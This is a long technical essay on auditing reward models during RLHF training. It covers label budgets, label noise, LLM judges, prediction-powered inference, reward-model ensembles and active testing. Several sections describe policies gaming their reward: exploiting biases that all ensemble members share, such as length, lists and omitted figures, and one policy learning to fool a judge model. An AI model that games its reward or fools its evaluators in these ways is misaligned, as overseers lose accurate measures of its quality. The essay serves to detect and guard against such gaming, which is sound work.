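The other change is to use the same prompts at every checkpoint. If the reward model tends to fail on the same prompts, those failures partly cancel when the team subtracts one checkpoint's accuracy from another's. A correlation of 0.3 between the two results on a prompt would reduce the 1,250 labels to about 870. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves that the benefit of such pairing depends on how the results vary together. Pairing generally helped in the paper's comparisons of machine translation systems. The drawback is that the audit never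 finds errors on prompts outside the fixed set.

### Rare flaws

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare problems. If a flaw appears in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. If the flaw appears in 0.1% of outputs, that chance rises to 74%, and an auditor would need to sample about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

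Even then, a single misranked pair out of 323 would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.3 points, so someone has to read the answers and recognise the flaw. Choosing outputs deliberately can find rare flaws with fewer labels, but the sample no longer represents the policy's output unless the team corrects for how it chose the outputs.

In the invented example of fabricated citations, one answer in a thousand has the flaw at the start, and there is a 52% chance that none of the 646 answers in 323 pairs has it. Once training has raised the share of flawed answers to 12.9%, about 73 of the 323 pairs contain one flawed and one sound answer, and the reward model misranks all of them. A random audit would almost certainly miss the problem at step 0 and easily detect it later. How much training the team wastes before detecting it depends on how far apart the audits are.

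### Errors in the labels

Suppose each label matches the true preference with probability c, and labelling errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors. The reward model then agrees with the label either when both are right or when both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

where a is now the true accuracy. With labels that are right 75% of the time, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 70%, and 80% appears as 65%. The noise halves the apparent fall, so detecting it takes about 1,370 labels per checkpoint instead of 196. A figure of 75% is not especially pessimistic, given the 73% estimated earlier for labels on the trained summarisation policy's pairs.

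Taking a majority vote among three labellers would make 84% of the labels right, but detecting the same fall would still take about 630 pairs, or 1,900 individual labels. With a fixed budget, it is more efficient to label more pairs once each and collect second labels on only enough of them to measure the noise.

If two labellers err independently and each is correct with probability c, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 62.5% when c is 75%. A team can therefore estimate c from the agreement rate and use it to correct the reward model's measured accuracy, but the result is imprecise. With 300 pairs labelled twice and 62.5% agreement, changing the agreement rate by one standard error (2.8 points) moves a corrected accuracy of 90% down to 86% or up to 95%.

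Still, every audit needs second labels, because label noise can change as the policy changes. If c falls from 82% to 73%, as the agreement rates in the summarisation project suggest, a reward model with a constant true accuracy of 80% appears to drop from 69% to 64%. Without second labels, the team would attribute the drop to the reward model.

Errors that labellers share with the reward model are more dangerous. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening that allows for two different error rates. Adapted to an audit, it reads

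true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the chance that the label agrees with the reward model when the reward model is right, and q₀ is the chance that the label contradicts it when it is wrong. If labellers and the reward model both overrate long answers, q₀ will be low. With q₁ at 75% and q₀ at 55%, a true fall from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 72% to 69%. Second labels from the same people can't reveal this problem. Estimating q₀ takes better labels on some of the pairs, for example from specialists who have time to check the facts.

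### People, specialists, models and automatic checks

A rule of thumb in a chapter published by Manning is that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while model-generated ones have little noise but more bias. For an audit, noise is usually the lesser problem, because collecting more labels reduces its effect and it can be measured by labeling the same items twice.

How often people agree depends on what they are comparing. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with one another on 66.9% of pairs of news summaries. When labellers made a small improvement to a summary, a separate group preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. These pairs have a known answer, so mixing some into each batch would check the labellers. They can also expose specific biases in the reward model. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people still preferred the improved version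 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

Specialists are necessary when ordinary labellers can't judge whether an answer is correct, as in medicine or advanced mathematics. Specialists still disagree with each other about taste. The summarisation researchers, for example, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Language-model judges agree with people often enough to be useful. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) cites 85% agreement between judge models and expert annotators on MT-Bench, a set of mostly open-ended questions. But it proves that an average score can still be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction at this rate, because the judge's errors may all be in the same direction. An average rate can also hide areas where agreement is low. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026)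 describes a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured as weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the replies.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that a judge grading one answer at a time may miss subtle differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. An audit should therefore have the judge compare pairs of answers and use the same version of the judge throughout the run.

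Judges do better when they have a reference answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a judge that could see the reference answer matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items. At least two annotators labeled each item, and a third settled any disagreements.

Automatic checks cost almost nothing where they apply. Agnihotri and Kapoor used an answer key to label every answer in their mathematics runs. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of a prompt that requires a lower-case reply, which a few lines of code can verify. However, such checks cover only part of what makes an answer good. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these checks typically rely on problems with accessible answers, whereas reward models are most useful where no such answers exist. An audit that uses only checkable prompts may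 provide little information about the reward model's accuracy on essays or advice.

### The price of ten audits

Few prices for preference labels are public, and Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. A November 2025 blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, gives $0.20 to $0.50 for a simple annotation and, for a more demanding preference pair, an estimate of $0.67 from Lee and others (2024). AfterQuery, which sells training data, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison and says that specialist knowledge costs more. For model labels, *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or about 4 cents each. That price is old, and current judges vary widely in cost.

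The table applies these prices to a training run with ten audits, each split equally between within-policy and cross-policy pairs. The $5 column uses an assumed value for "several dollars".

| Aim for each type of pair | Labels in the run | People at $0.67 | Specialists at $5 | Model judge at $0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval of ±5 points at 70% accuracy | 6,460 | $4,300 | $32,300 | $260 |
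| 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70% | 25,000 | $16,750 | $125,000 | $1,000 |
| Interval of ±2 points at 70% accuracy | 40,340 | $27,000 | $202,000 | $1,600 |

Labelling a fifth of the pairs a second time adds 20% to the prices in the human columns. The prices also leave out the cost of recruiting labellers, writing instructions and checking quality.

These sums are modest for a large developer. Lambert puts a relatively small contract for human preference data at about $500,000. The cheapest human audit in the table would add around 1% to that, and the specialist version about 6%. A small research group might find even $4,300 hard to justify for every run.

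Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lambert describes a typical contract as delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks, with work on mathematics and coding booked weeks in advance. A policy can change a lot in a week of training, so a team that needs results during the run has to keep labellers on standby or pause training until the labels arrive. A team that can wait can store the sampled answers and label them later. This still shows which checkpoint to keep, but it can't recover the compute already used.

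### Combining model labels with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge's cheap labels to reduce the number of human labels needed, and it requires no assumptions about the judge. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientific data in general.

In an audit, the judge labels a large random sample of pairs, and people label a small one. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled. The estimate is then

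accuracy = J_large + (H_small − J_small)

where J_large is the share of the large sample on which the reward model agrees with the judge. H_small and J_small are the shares of the small sample on which it agrees with the people and with the judge. For example, suppose the reward model agrees with the judge on 78% of 10,000 pairs. On 250 further pairs, it agrees with the judge on 77% and with people on 70%. The judge makes the reward model look 7 points too accurate on the small sample, so the corrected estimate is 71%.

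This saves labels because the human labels are needed only to estimate the difference between people's verdicts and the judge's. Suppose the judge and people agree on 85% of pairs, and the reward model's accuracy is 70% by either set of labels. The difference is zero on 85% of pairs and plus or minus one on the rest, so its variance is 0.15. With human labels alone, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. With plentiful judge labels, the 323 human labels needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 points therefore fall to 323 × 0.15/0.21, or about 231.

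Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve on this by multiplying both judge terms by a number λ. If λ is 0, the formula ignores the judge, and if it is 1, the formula is the original one. The best value depends on how closely the judge's results track the human ones, and the team can estimate it from the small sample. The required number of human labels then becomes

human labels = (labels needed without a judge) × (1 − ρ²)

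where ρ is the correlation, across pairs, between "the reward model agrees with people" and "the reward model agrees with the judge". In the example, ρ is 0.64 and the number falls to about 190.

The estimate stays correct even when the judge shares the reward model's mistakes, because the small human-labelled sample measures how much the judge overstates the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reward model ranks 70% of pairs as people do, and the judge agrees with it on all of those pairs and half of the rest. The judge then agrees with people on 85% of pairs, but used alone it would put the reward model's accuracy at 85% too. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge's figure is 15 points too high on average, and subtracting that error brings the estimate back to 70%. The tuned method again needs about 190 human labels.

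In the extreme case, the judge is a copy of the reward model and agrees with it on every pair. Its labels then contain no information about the reward model's errors, ρ is effectively zero, and the audit needs all 323 human labels. A bad judge wastes the money spent on it but doesn't bias the result. But the method can't correct errors in the human labels.

**How many human labels a judge can save.** Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned version using only yes-or-no results from the judge and the people. They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model under evaluation cannot save more than half of the labels. In an audit, the judge must therefore rank pairs more accurately than the reward model to save more than half. In their experiments, savings above half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An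 audit may be a favourable case because the judge labels only a few thousand pairs, so it can be much larger and slower than the reward model.

If the reward model's accuracy is still 70% by both sets of labels, raising the judge's agreement with people from 85% to 90% would cut the human labels needed from 190 to about 136. But noise in the human labels limits this agreement. If each label is right only 75% of the time, even a perfect judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs. In the earlier case where a true accuracy of 90% appears as 70%, that judge would cut the human labels needed only from 323 to about 288. The method is therefore most useful with careful labels, which are expensive.

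Whether using the judge saves money depends on the price of a human label. With 2,000 judge-labelled pairs instead of an unlimited supply, the example needs about 202 human labels. For an audit with both types of pair, this saves 242 human labels but takes about 4,400 judgements, which cost $176 at the 2023 price of 4 cents each. At $0.67 per human label, the saved labels are worth $162, so the team would lose $14. At $5 per label, they are worth $1,210.

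**Each checkpoint needs new human labels.** It would be much cheaper to measure the judge's errors once, at the start of training, and apply the same correction throughout. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their correction remains valid on new answers if the judge's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether those rates carry over from one model's answers to another's. On biology questions, one judge was far better at telling right from wrong on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B than on those from Gemma 3 12B. Its accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong answers came to 138% for Qwen and 109% for Gemma, where 100% is no better than chance. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to the confident but false conclusion that the worse model was better.

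Two checkpoints of one policy are more alike than Qwen and Gemma, but training can move the policy towards answers that a judge gets wrong. The human-labelled pairs should therefore be a fresh random sample from the current checkpoint. Kim notes that the formula for how many human labels to collect needs an estimate of ρ from a pilot study, and a pilot on the starting policy's answers may overestimate ρ for later checkpoints.

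No one appears to have published a use of prediction-powered inference to track a reward model during policy training. Existing work on language models uses it to estimate win rates, the quality of single models and, in the experiments of Gao, Sicilia and Shi, differences between translation systems. The mathematics carries over directly, but nobody has measured how well a judge's verdicts correlate with people's on answers from late in training. If the policy learns to fool the judge, as one policy did with gpt-oss-120b, the correlation could collapse. The estimate would remain unbiased but its interval would widen, so a team that plans on 190 human labels should budget for the other 133 as well.

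## Disagreement among reward models as a warning sign

An audit needs fresh labels at every checkpoint, but an ensemble of several reward models can score the same answers without any. Differences between their scores might show when the policy has moved to answers that none of them can judge reliably. This disagreement often rises during training, but it tracks error only weakly and can fall while accuracy collapses.

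### Building an ensemble

The members of an ensemble must differ in some way, and the compute needed depends on how much of the training is repeated for each member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated nearly all of it. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds to vary the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

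Coste and colleagues started all five ensemble members from one pretrained model and changed only the fine-tuning seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the preference data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) also resampled the data. For each member, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so each member learned from a different half of the data.

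Ensembles need less computation and memory when their members share most of their weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, and each member can have its own set. To save even more, the members can share everything except a small scoring layer, called a head.

| What differs | Training for K members | Memory for scoring | Passes through the network per answer |
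|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | K pretraining and K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K |
| Fine-tuning seed or data resample | K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K |
| LoRA matrices | K light fine-tuning runs | One model, K sets of matrices | K |
| Head | One network, K tiny heads | One model, K heads | 1 |

Five separate reward models of 7 billion parameters each take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a single model of that size with five heads takes up about 14. The ten-member ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) has only 20,480 trainable parameters in its heads and returns all ten scores in one pass.

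The evidence is mixed on whether ensembles that use less compute are good enough. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained policies against three full reward models and against one network with three heads, and the policies reached similar gold rewards. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads.

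A team that wants only a warning sign can also do less scoring by having one reward model supply the training reward while the others score a sample of answers at each checkpoint. With 1,000 answers and four extra models, that adds 4,000 scores per checkpoint, which is very little in a run that scores millions of answers.

### Mean, spread and lower bound

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods discussed below, uses the standard formulas. For K members with scores r₁ to r_K,

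mean = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

spread = √[Σ (r_k − mean)² / (K − 1)]

lower bound = mean − c × spread

where c sets how cautious the bound is. Here are invented scores from five members for two answers to one prompt, with c at 1.

| | Five scores | Mean | Spread | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| Answer B | 4.5, 1.0, 2.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

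B has the higher mean but A has the higher lower bound, because two members give B a very high score and the others don't.

The spread of raw scores can overstate disagreement, because each reward model in an ensemble has its own arbitrary zero point. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way and scored RewardBench's pairs on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning pairs, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the better answer's score but only 0.09 for the difference between the two answers' scores. Almost all the apparent disagreement came from different zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a training penalty that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

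For pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure is the disagreement rate. This is the share of answer pairs that two members rank in opposite order, averaged over all pairings of members. In the example, three members prefer B and two prefer A, so 6 of the 10 pairings disagree. The zero point and scale of the scores don't affect this measure.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for disagreement as a warning sign runs as follows:

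1. Members agree on answers like those in the preference data, because the data constrained them.
2. They differ on unfamiliar answers, where nothing constrained them.
3. Where members differ, some of them must be wrong, so rising disagreement on the policy's current outputs signals falling accuracy.

Reward models can have similar accuracy and still disagree with each other. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 largest reward models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two reward models that each rank 70% of pairs correctly could disagree on as many as 60% of them.

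Ensemble members can also differ widely on easy, familiar pairs. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the variance of the score difference averaged 2.37 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 0.80 on its difficult ones, although reward models are usually much more accurate on the ordinary pairs. A likely reason is that easy pairs have large score differences, so members can agree on which response is better but disagree on how much better it is. This is another reason to monitor rankings instead of scores.

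There is good evidence that reward models disagree more as the policy trains. Eisenstein and colleagues had two reward models with different pretraining seeds each pick the best of 16 answers, and they chose different answers more than half the time. The researchers also followed several policies through reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same seed.

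The reward models probably diverged for more than one reason. Some pairs included the reward model used to train the policy, and training rewarded the policy for exploiting that model's errors. The five summaries may also have become harder to tell apart, as may have happened in the 2020 summarisation project, where agreement between human labellers fell too. More comparisons between nearly equal summaries would raise disagreement and lower accuracy, but mistakes in those comparisons do little harm.

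### Training against the ensemble

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues used ensembles to prevent overoptimisation, not just to detect it. They tried three ways of combining the scores of five reward models into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n selection, the lowest score and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but the mean did not. With PPO, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

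The study also tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. The level of disagreement therefore depends on the quality of the preference data, and only its change from a baseline can indicate how the policy has moved.

With noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty on it, because the policy had learned to avoid answers on which the ensemble members differed. This improved the gold reward but made disagreement less useful as a warning sign, since a policy trained to keep disagreement low will do so whether or not its answers are good. A team that wants the higher gold reward and a useful warning sign should keep some members out of the reward and use those only for monitoring.

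Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion two months later, using human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. Training on an ensemble still helped. In best-of-n selection with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by five members with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to an even larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, however, the larger model's scores for some policies still fell as their training reward rose, though least often with separately pretrained members. Human preferences may be a harder test because, unlike random label errors, they contain consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for length, that every member can learn and exaggerate.

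### How closely disagreement tracks error

The third premise is the weakest. Gleave and Irving tested it directly in March 2022, on the Reddit summaries from the 2020 project. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from those probabilities. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the error of the ensemble's combined prediction.

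The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with an ensemble of three reward models and was highest, at 0.36, with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Reward models trained on comparisons selected for labeling by disagreement were also no more accurate than ones trained on randomly selected comparisons.

A correlation of 0.36 is still somewhat useful for finding bad judgements. If disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, about 25% of the pairs in the top tenth for disagreement are also in the top tenth for error, compared with 10% by chance. Someone who read only those pairs would find the largest errors two and a half times as fast as in a random sample, but would miss three-quarters of them.

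Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they had all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the members with the same blind spots. They suggested pretraining several models, as Eisenstein and colleagues later did. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to answers picked by a member with the same pretraining than to answers picked by one with different pretraining. A second reward model built from the same pretrained model is therefore likely to repeat some of the first one's mistakes. Separate pretraining made the ensemble more diverse and its policies better, but the experiments did not establish how much more closely its disagreement tracked error.

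*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four methods that need less compute under the same conditions: 20 small heads, 8 sets of LoRA matrices, random dropout of parts of one network, and a single head with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from reward models built on that family, and tested them on RewardBench. Each method gave every answer an interval of plausible scores, and a judgement counted as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. In the five-score example, with c at 2, the interval for A is 1.7 to 2.3 and the interval for B is −1.0 to 6.0. These overlap, so the preference for B is not confident.

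The main score rewarded confident correct judgements and penalised confident mistakes. No method was best throughout. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the network frozen gained most from starting with a model already trained to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually within 10 percentage points. The intervals also passed their calibration test, but that test penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so a method could pass by making all its intervals wide.

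These results can help a team choose a starting model. They don't show whether uncertainty rises when a policy begins to exploit the reward model, because *RewardUQ* tested only on a static benchmark. It also didn't test any ensembles with separately pretrained members.

### What agreement leaves open

For rankings, the link between disagreement and error is exact. When two members rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them is right and the other wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. So

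average error rate of two members = d/2 + s

where d is their disagreement rate and s is the share of pairs that both rank wrongly. If two members disagree on 20% of pairs, their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. That is a real finding, and it costs no labels. But there is no useful lower limit on accuracy, because s could be anything from 0 to 80%.

Estimating accuracy from the disagreement rate d requires an assumption about s. If the members all have the same accuracy a and make mistakes independently, then d = 2a(1 − a). Under this assumption, a disagreement rate of 20% implies an accuracy of 89%, provided that the members do better than chance. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower.

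Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes the missing premise, that the expected reward error is no larger than some increasing function of uncertainty. Singha measures uncertainty by disagreement between models and between annotators. The method built on this assumption greatly reduced reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robots, but for language models there is direct evidence against the assumption.

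### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found the same habits in policies trained on single members and on the separately pretrained ensemble:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's answers became lists when it trained on the ensemble, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the data were lists, and the same share of the rejected ones.
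- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the original post.
- **Missing numbers.** News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out figures, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong.

All the reward models in the ensemble scored these features highly, so averaging their scores did not remove the incentive, and their agreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree on cases near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern, such as giving longer responses higher scores.

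An invented example shows how this affects the disagreement rate. A policy can write short, sound answers or long, confident ones full of unsupported detail, and the long ones are always worse. Every member of the ensemble prefers a long answer to a short one. When both answers are short, each member picks the better one 75% of the time, and any two members disagree on 30% of pairs. When both are long, the members mostly pick the longer one, which is better only half the time, and any two members disagree on 5% of pairs.

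| Long answers in the policy's output | Disagreement rate | Accuracy implied by independent errors | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 82% | 74% |
| 50% | 9% | 95% | 31% |
| 90% | 4% | 98% | 41% |

As the policy exploits the reward models' shared bias toward longer answers, their disagreement falls by more than two-thirds and their true accuracy drops below chance. A team that treated agreement as evidence of accuracy would therefore be most confident when nearly all the answers were bad.

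Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that this limit applies to any statistic computed from the scores. Suppose a member's error on an answer is e + u, where e is the error common to all members and u is that member's own error, independent of the rest. Then

variance of the ensemble's average error = variance of e + (variance of u)/K

average squared spread = variance of u

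Adding members shrinks only the second part of the first line, and the shared error does not appear in the spread at all. They prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores, because if an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. The scores therefore fit a good answer judged fairly just as well as a bad answer that every member overrates. Telling the two apart takes outside evidence about quality, such as human labels or an answer key.

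In practice, reward models can share much of their error. If K models are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent models would. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The panel may be worth somewhat more than 1.5, because they measured quality with another reward model, whose mistakes look like an error that all four share.

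Building the ensemble from different large models would not necessarily solve the problem. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the strategy that fooled gpt-oss-120b also received high scores from GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of those two judges might well have agreed that the answers were good.

### Watching disagreement during a run

Disagreement works best as a trigger for a labelled audit. At each checkpoint, the team can sample pairs of answers from the current policy, have every reward model in the ensemble rank them, and compare the disagreement rate with its value at step 0. A sample of 1,000 pairs is enough to estimate a rate of 30% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. At least one member of the ensemble should have different pretraining from the reward model that trains the policy and should play no part in the reward.

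A clear rise in disagreement justifies an early audit. The reward model may have become less accurate, or the answers may only have become harder to tell apart, and labels can help distinguish the two. The pairs with the most disagreement are also worth reading, because they are more likely than average to contain a new kind of mistake. But they are not a random sample, so the reward model's accuracy on them alone would not measure its on-policy accuracy.

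A sharp fall in disagreement while the reward climbs is also a reason to check the policy's answers. The reward models may agree more because the policy has improved, or because it has found something they all overrate. Steady disagreement does not rule out this problem, since the errors the models share can grow while their separate errors stay the same.

For this reason, high disagreement can justify extra audits, but scheduled audits should always go ahead even when disagreement is low. In the hypothetical run, an alarm for rising disagreement would never have gone off, but a random audit of 323 pairs at the halfway point would have put the reward model's accuracy at about 31%, give or take 5 points.

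## Choosing which outputs to label

A team with 10,000 fresh pairs of answers and money for 300 labels has to choose which pairs people will label. Active labelling means choosing those pairs deliberately instead of at random. It can find more of a reward model's mistakes for the same money, but the error rate on the labelled pairs is then no longer a reliable estimate of the error rate on all 10,000.

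Researchers label outputs either to train a reward model or to measure its accuracy, and papers often blur the two purposes. Training labels should improve the model as much as possible, while measurement labels should give a precise estimate of its accuracy across all the policy's outputs. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar et al., 2021) explains why a selection that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Questions on which people are evenly split add little to training, because more labels won't settle them, but a measurement has to include them. A biased selection can even help training by partly cancelling another bias, whereas in a measurement it directly biases the result.

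### Why disputed pairs give the wrong accuracy

Suppose a second reward model also ranks the 10,000 pairs and disagrees with the first on 2,000 of them. Suppose also that the first model is right on 55% of the disputed pairs and 85% of the others, or 79% overall. A team that labels 300 of the disputed pairs will measure an accuracy of about 55%, which is 24 points too low.

A team that labels 200 disputed pairs and 100 others will find 195 correct rankings out of 300, or 65%, which is still too low. It can correct this by weighting each labelled pair by one divided by its chance of selection:

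| | Disputed pairs | Other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs labelled | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 1.25% | |
| Weight of each labelled pair | 10 | 80 | |
| Labelled pairs ranked correctly | 110 | 85 | 195 |
| Correct rankings after weighting | 1,100 | 6,800 | 7,900 |

The weighted total is 7,900 out of 10,000, or 79%. This is the importance weighting described earlier, except that the team knows the selection chances exactly because it sets them.

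Without weights, the estimate can also be too high. When two reward models disagree on a pair, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on disputed pairs is always 50%. In the earlier invented run with long answers, labeling only disputed pairs would have given an estimate of 50% when the true accuracy was 31%.

Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate noisier. The 200–100 split above gives a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 random labels. The best split, 77 disputed pairs and 223 others, gives 2.2, which is what about 335 random labels would give. The gain is small because more than half of the reward model's mistakes (1,200 of 2,100) are on undisputed pairs.

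### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues call this kind of measurement active testing. Their method draws examples one at a time from a pool, without putting any back, and may update the selection chances after every label. For a pool of N examples and a budget of M labels, the weight of the m-th label is

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the chance that the draw had of picking that example. Under random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. An example with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half, provided the pool is much larger than the budget.

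Active testing measures accuracy by picking examples in proportion to the estimated chance that the model is wrong. The estimate should come from a different model, called a surrogate, because a model's own confidence can't be used to find its confident mistakes. For one image classifier trained on only 250 pictures, choosing examples by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate tested was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, apparently because it made different mistakes from the classifier. With classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures and ensembles as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on the hardest.

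They also tried a rule popular for choosing training data, which picks examples where more data could remove the uncertainty. It gave less precise estimates than picking the examples on which the classifier was least certain.

Reward models may benefit less than image classifiers, because different reward models make many of the same mistakes and human preference labels are noisy. Selecting pairs in proportion to their chance of error can also favour likely errors too strongly when each judgement is scored only as right or wrong. In the example with 2,000 disputed pairs, it would make each disputed pair three times as likely to be labelled as an undisputed one, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample.

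### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive a gentler rule and combine it with predictions from a model. In an audit, let f be 1 if a judge agrees with the reward model on a pair and 0 if not. Let Y be the same result for a person, and π the pair's chance of being sent to that person. Then

estimated accuracy = average over all pairs of [f + (Y − f)/π if a person labelled the pair, or f if not]

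If π is the same for every pair, this is the prediction-powered inference described earlier. The estimate is unbiased whatever the quality of the judge, and its variance with n pairs in the pool is

variance = (1/n) × {variance of Y + average of [(Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]}

Errors in the judge's predictions therefore matter most on pairs that are unlikely to be selected. The best rule makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(Y − f)²].

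Suppose the judge from the audit example, which agrees with people on 85% of pairs, also gives a confidence for each verdict. It agrees with people 95% of the time on the 75% of pairs where its confidence is high, and 55% of the time on the rest. The expected squared errors are 0.05 and 0.45, a ratio of 9. The chance of sending a pair to a person should scale with the square root of its expected squared error, so it should be three times as high for a low-confidence pair. An interval of plus or minus 5 points then takes about 173 human labels, compared with 231 if the judge is used but people label random pairs, and 323 with no judge.

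Every pair needs some chance of being selected for labeling. Suppose the team never labels the high-confidence pairs, and the policy then learns to write answers that fool the judge. The estimate would still use the judge's verdicts on those pairs, however wrong they became, and weighting could not correct the errors because those pairs would have no labels to weight.

Giving a pair a very small chance of selection causes a different problem. If a pair with a 1-in-1,000 chance is labeled and the judge was wrong about it, that one label moves the estimate for a pool of 10,000 by 10 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform random sampling. If half of a 300-label budget is spent this way, every pair has at least a 1.5% chance of selection, and no single label can move the estimate by more than 0.7 points. They use an even split by default when they choose labels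 one at a time. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum chance for every example.

In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer labels in the best case than random labelling without predictions. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) extends the method with a range of selection rules that all use the same budget, and estimates from the data which one to use.

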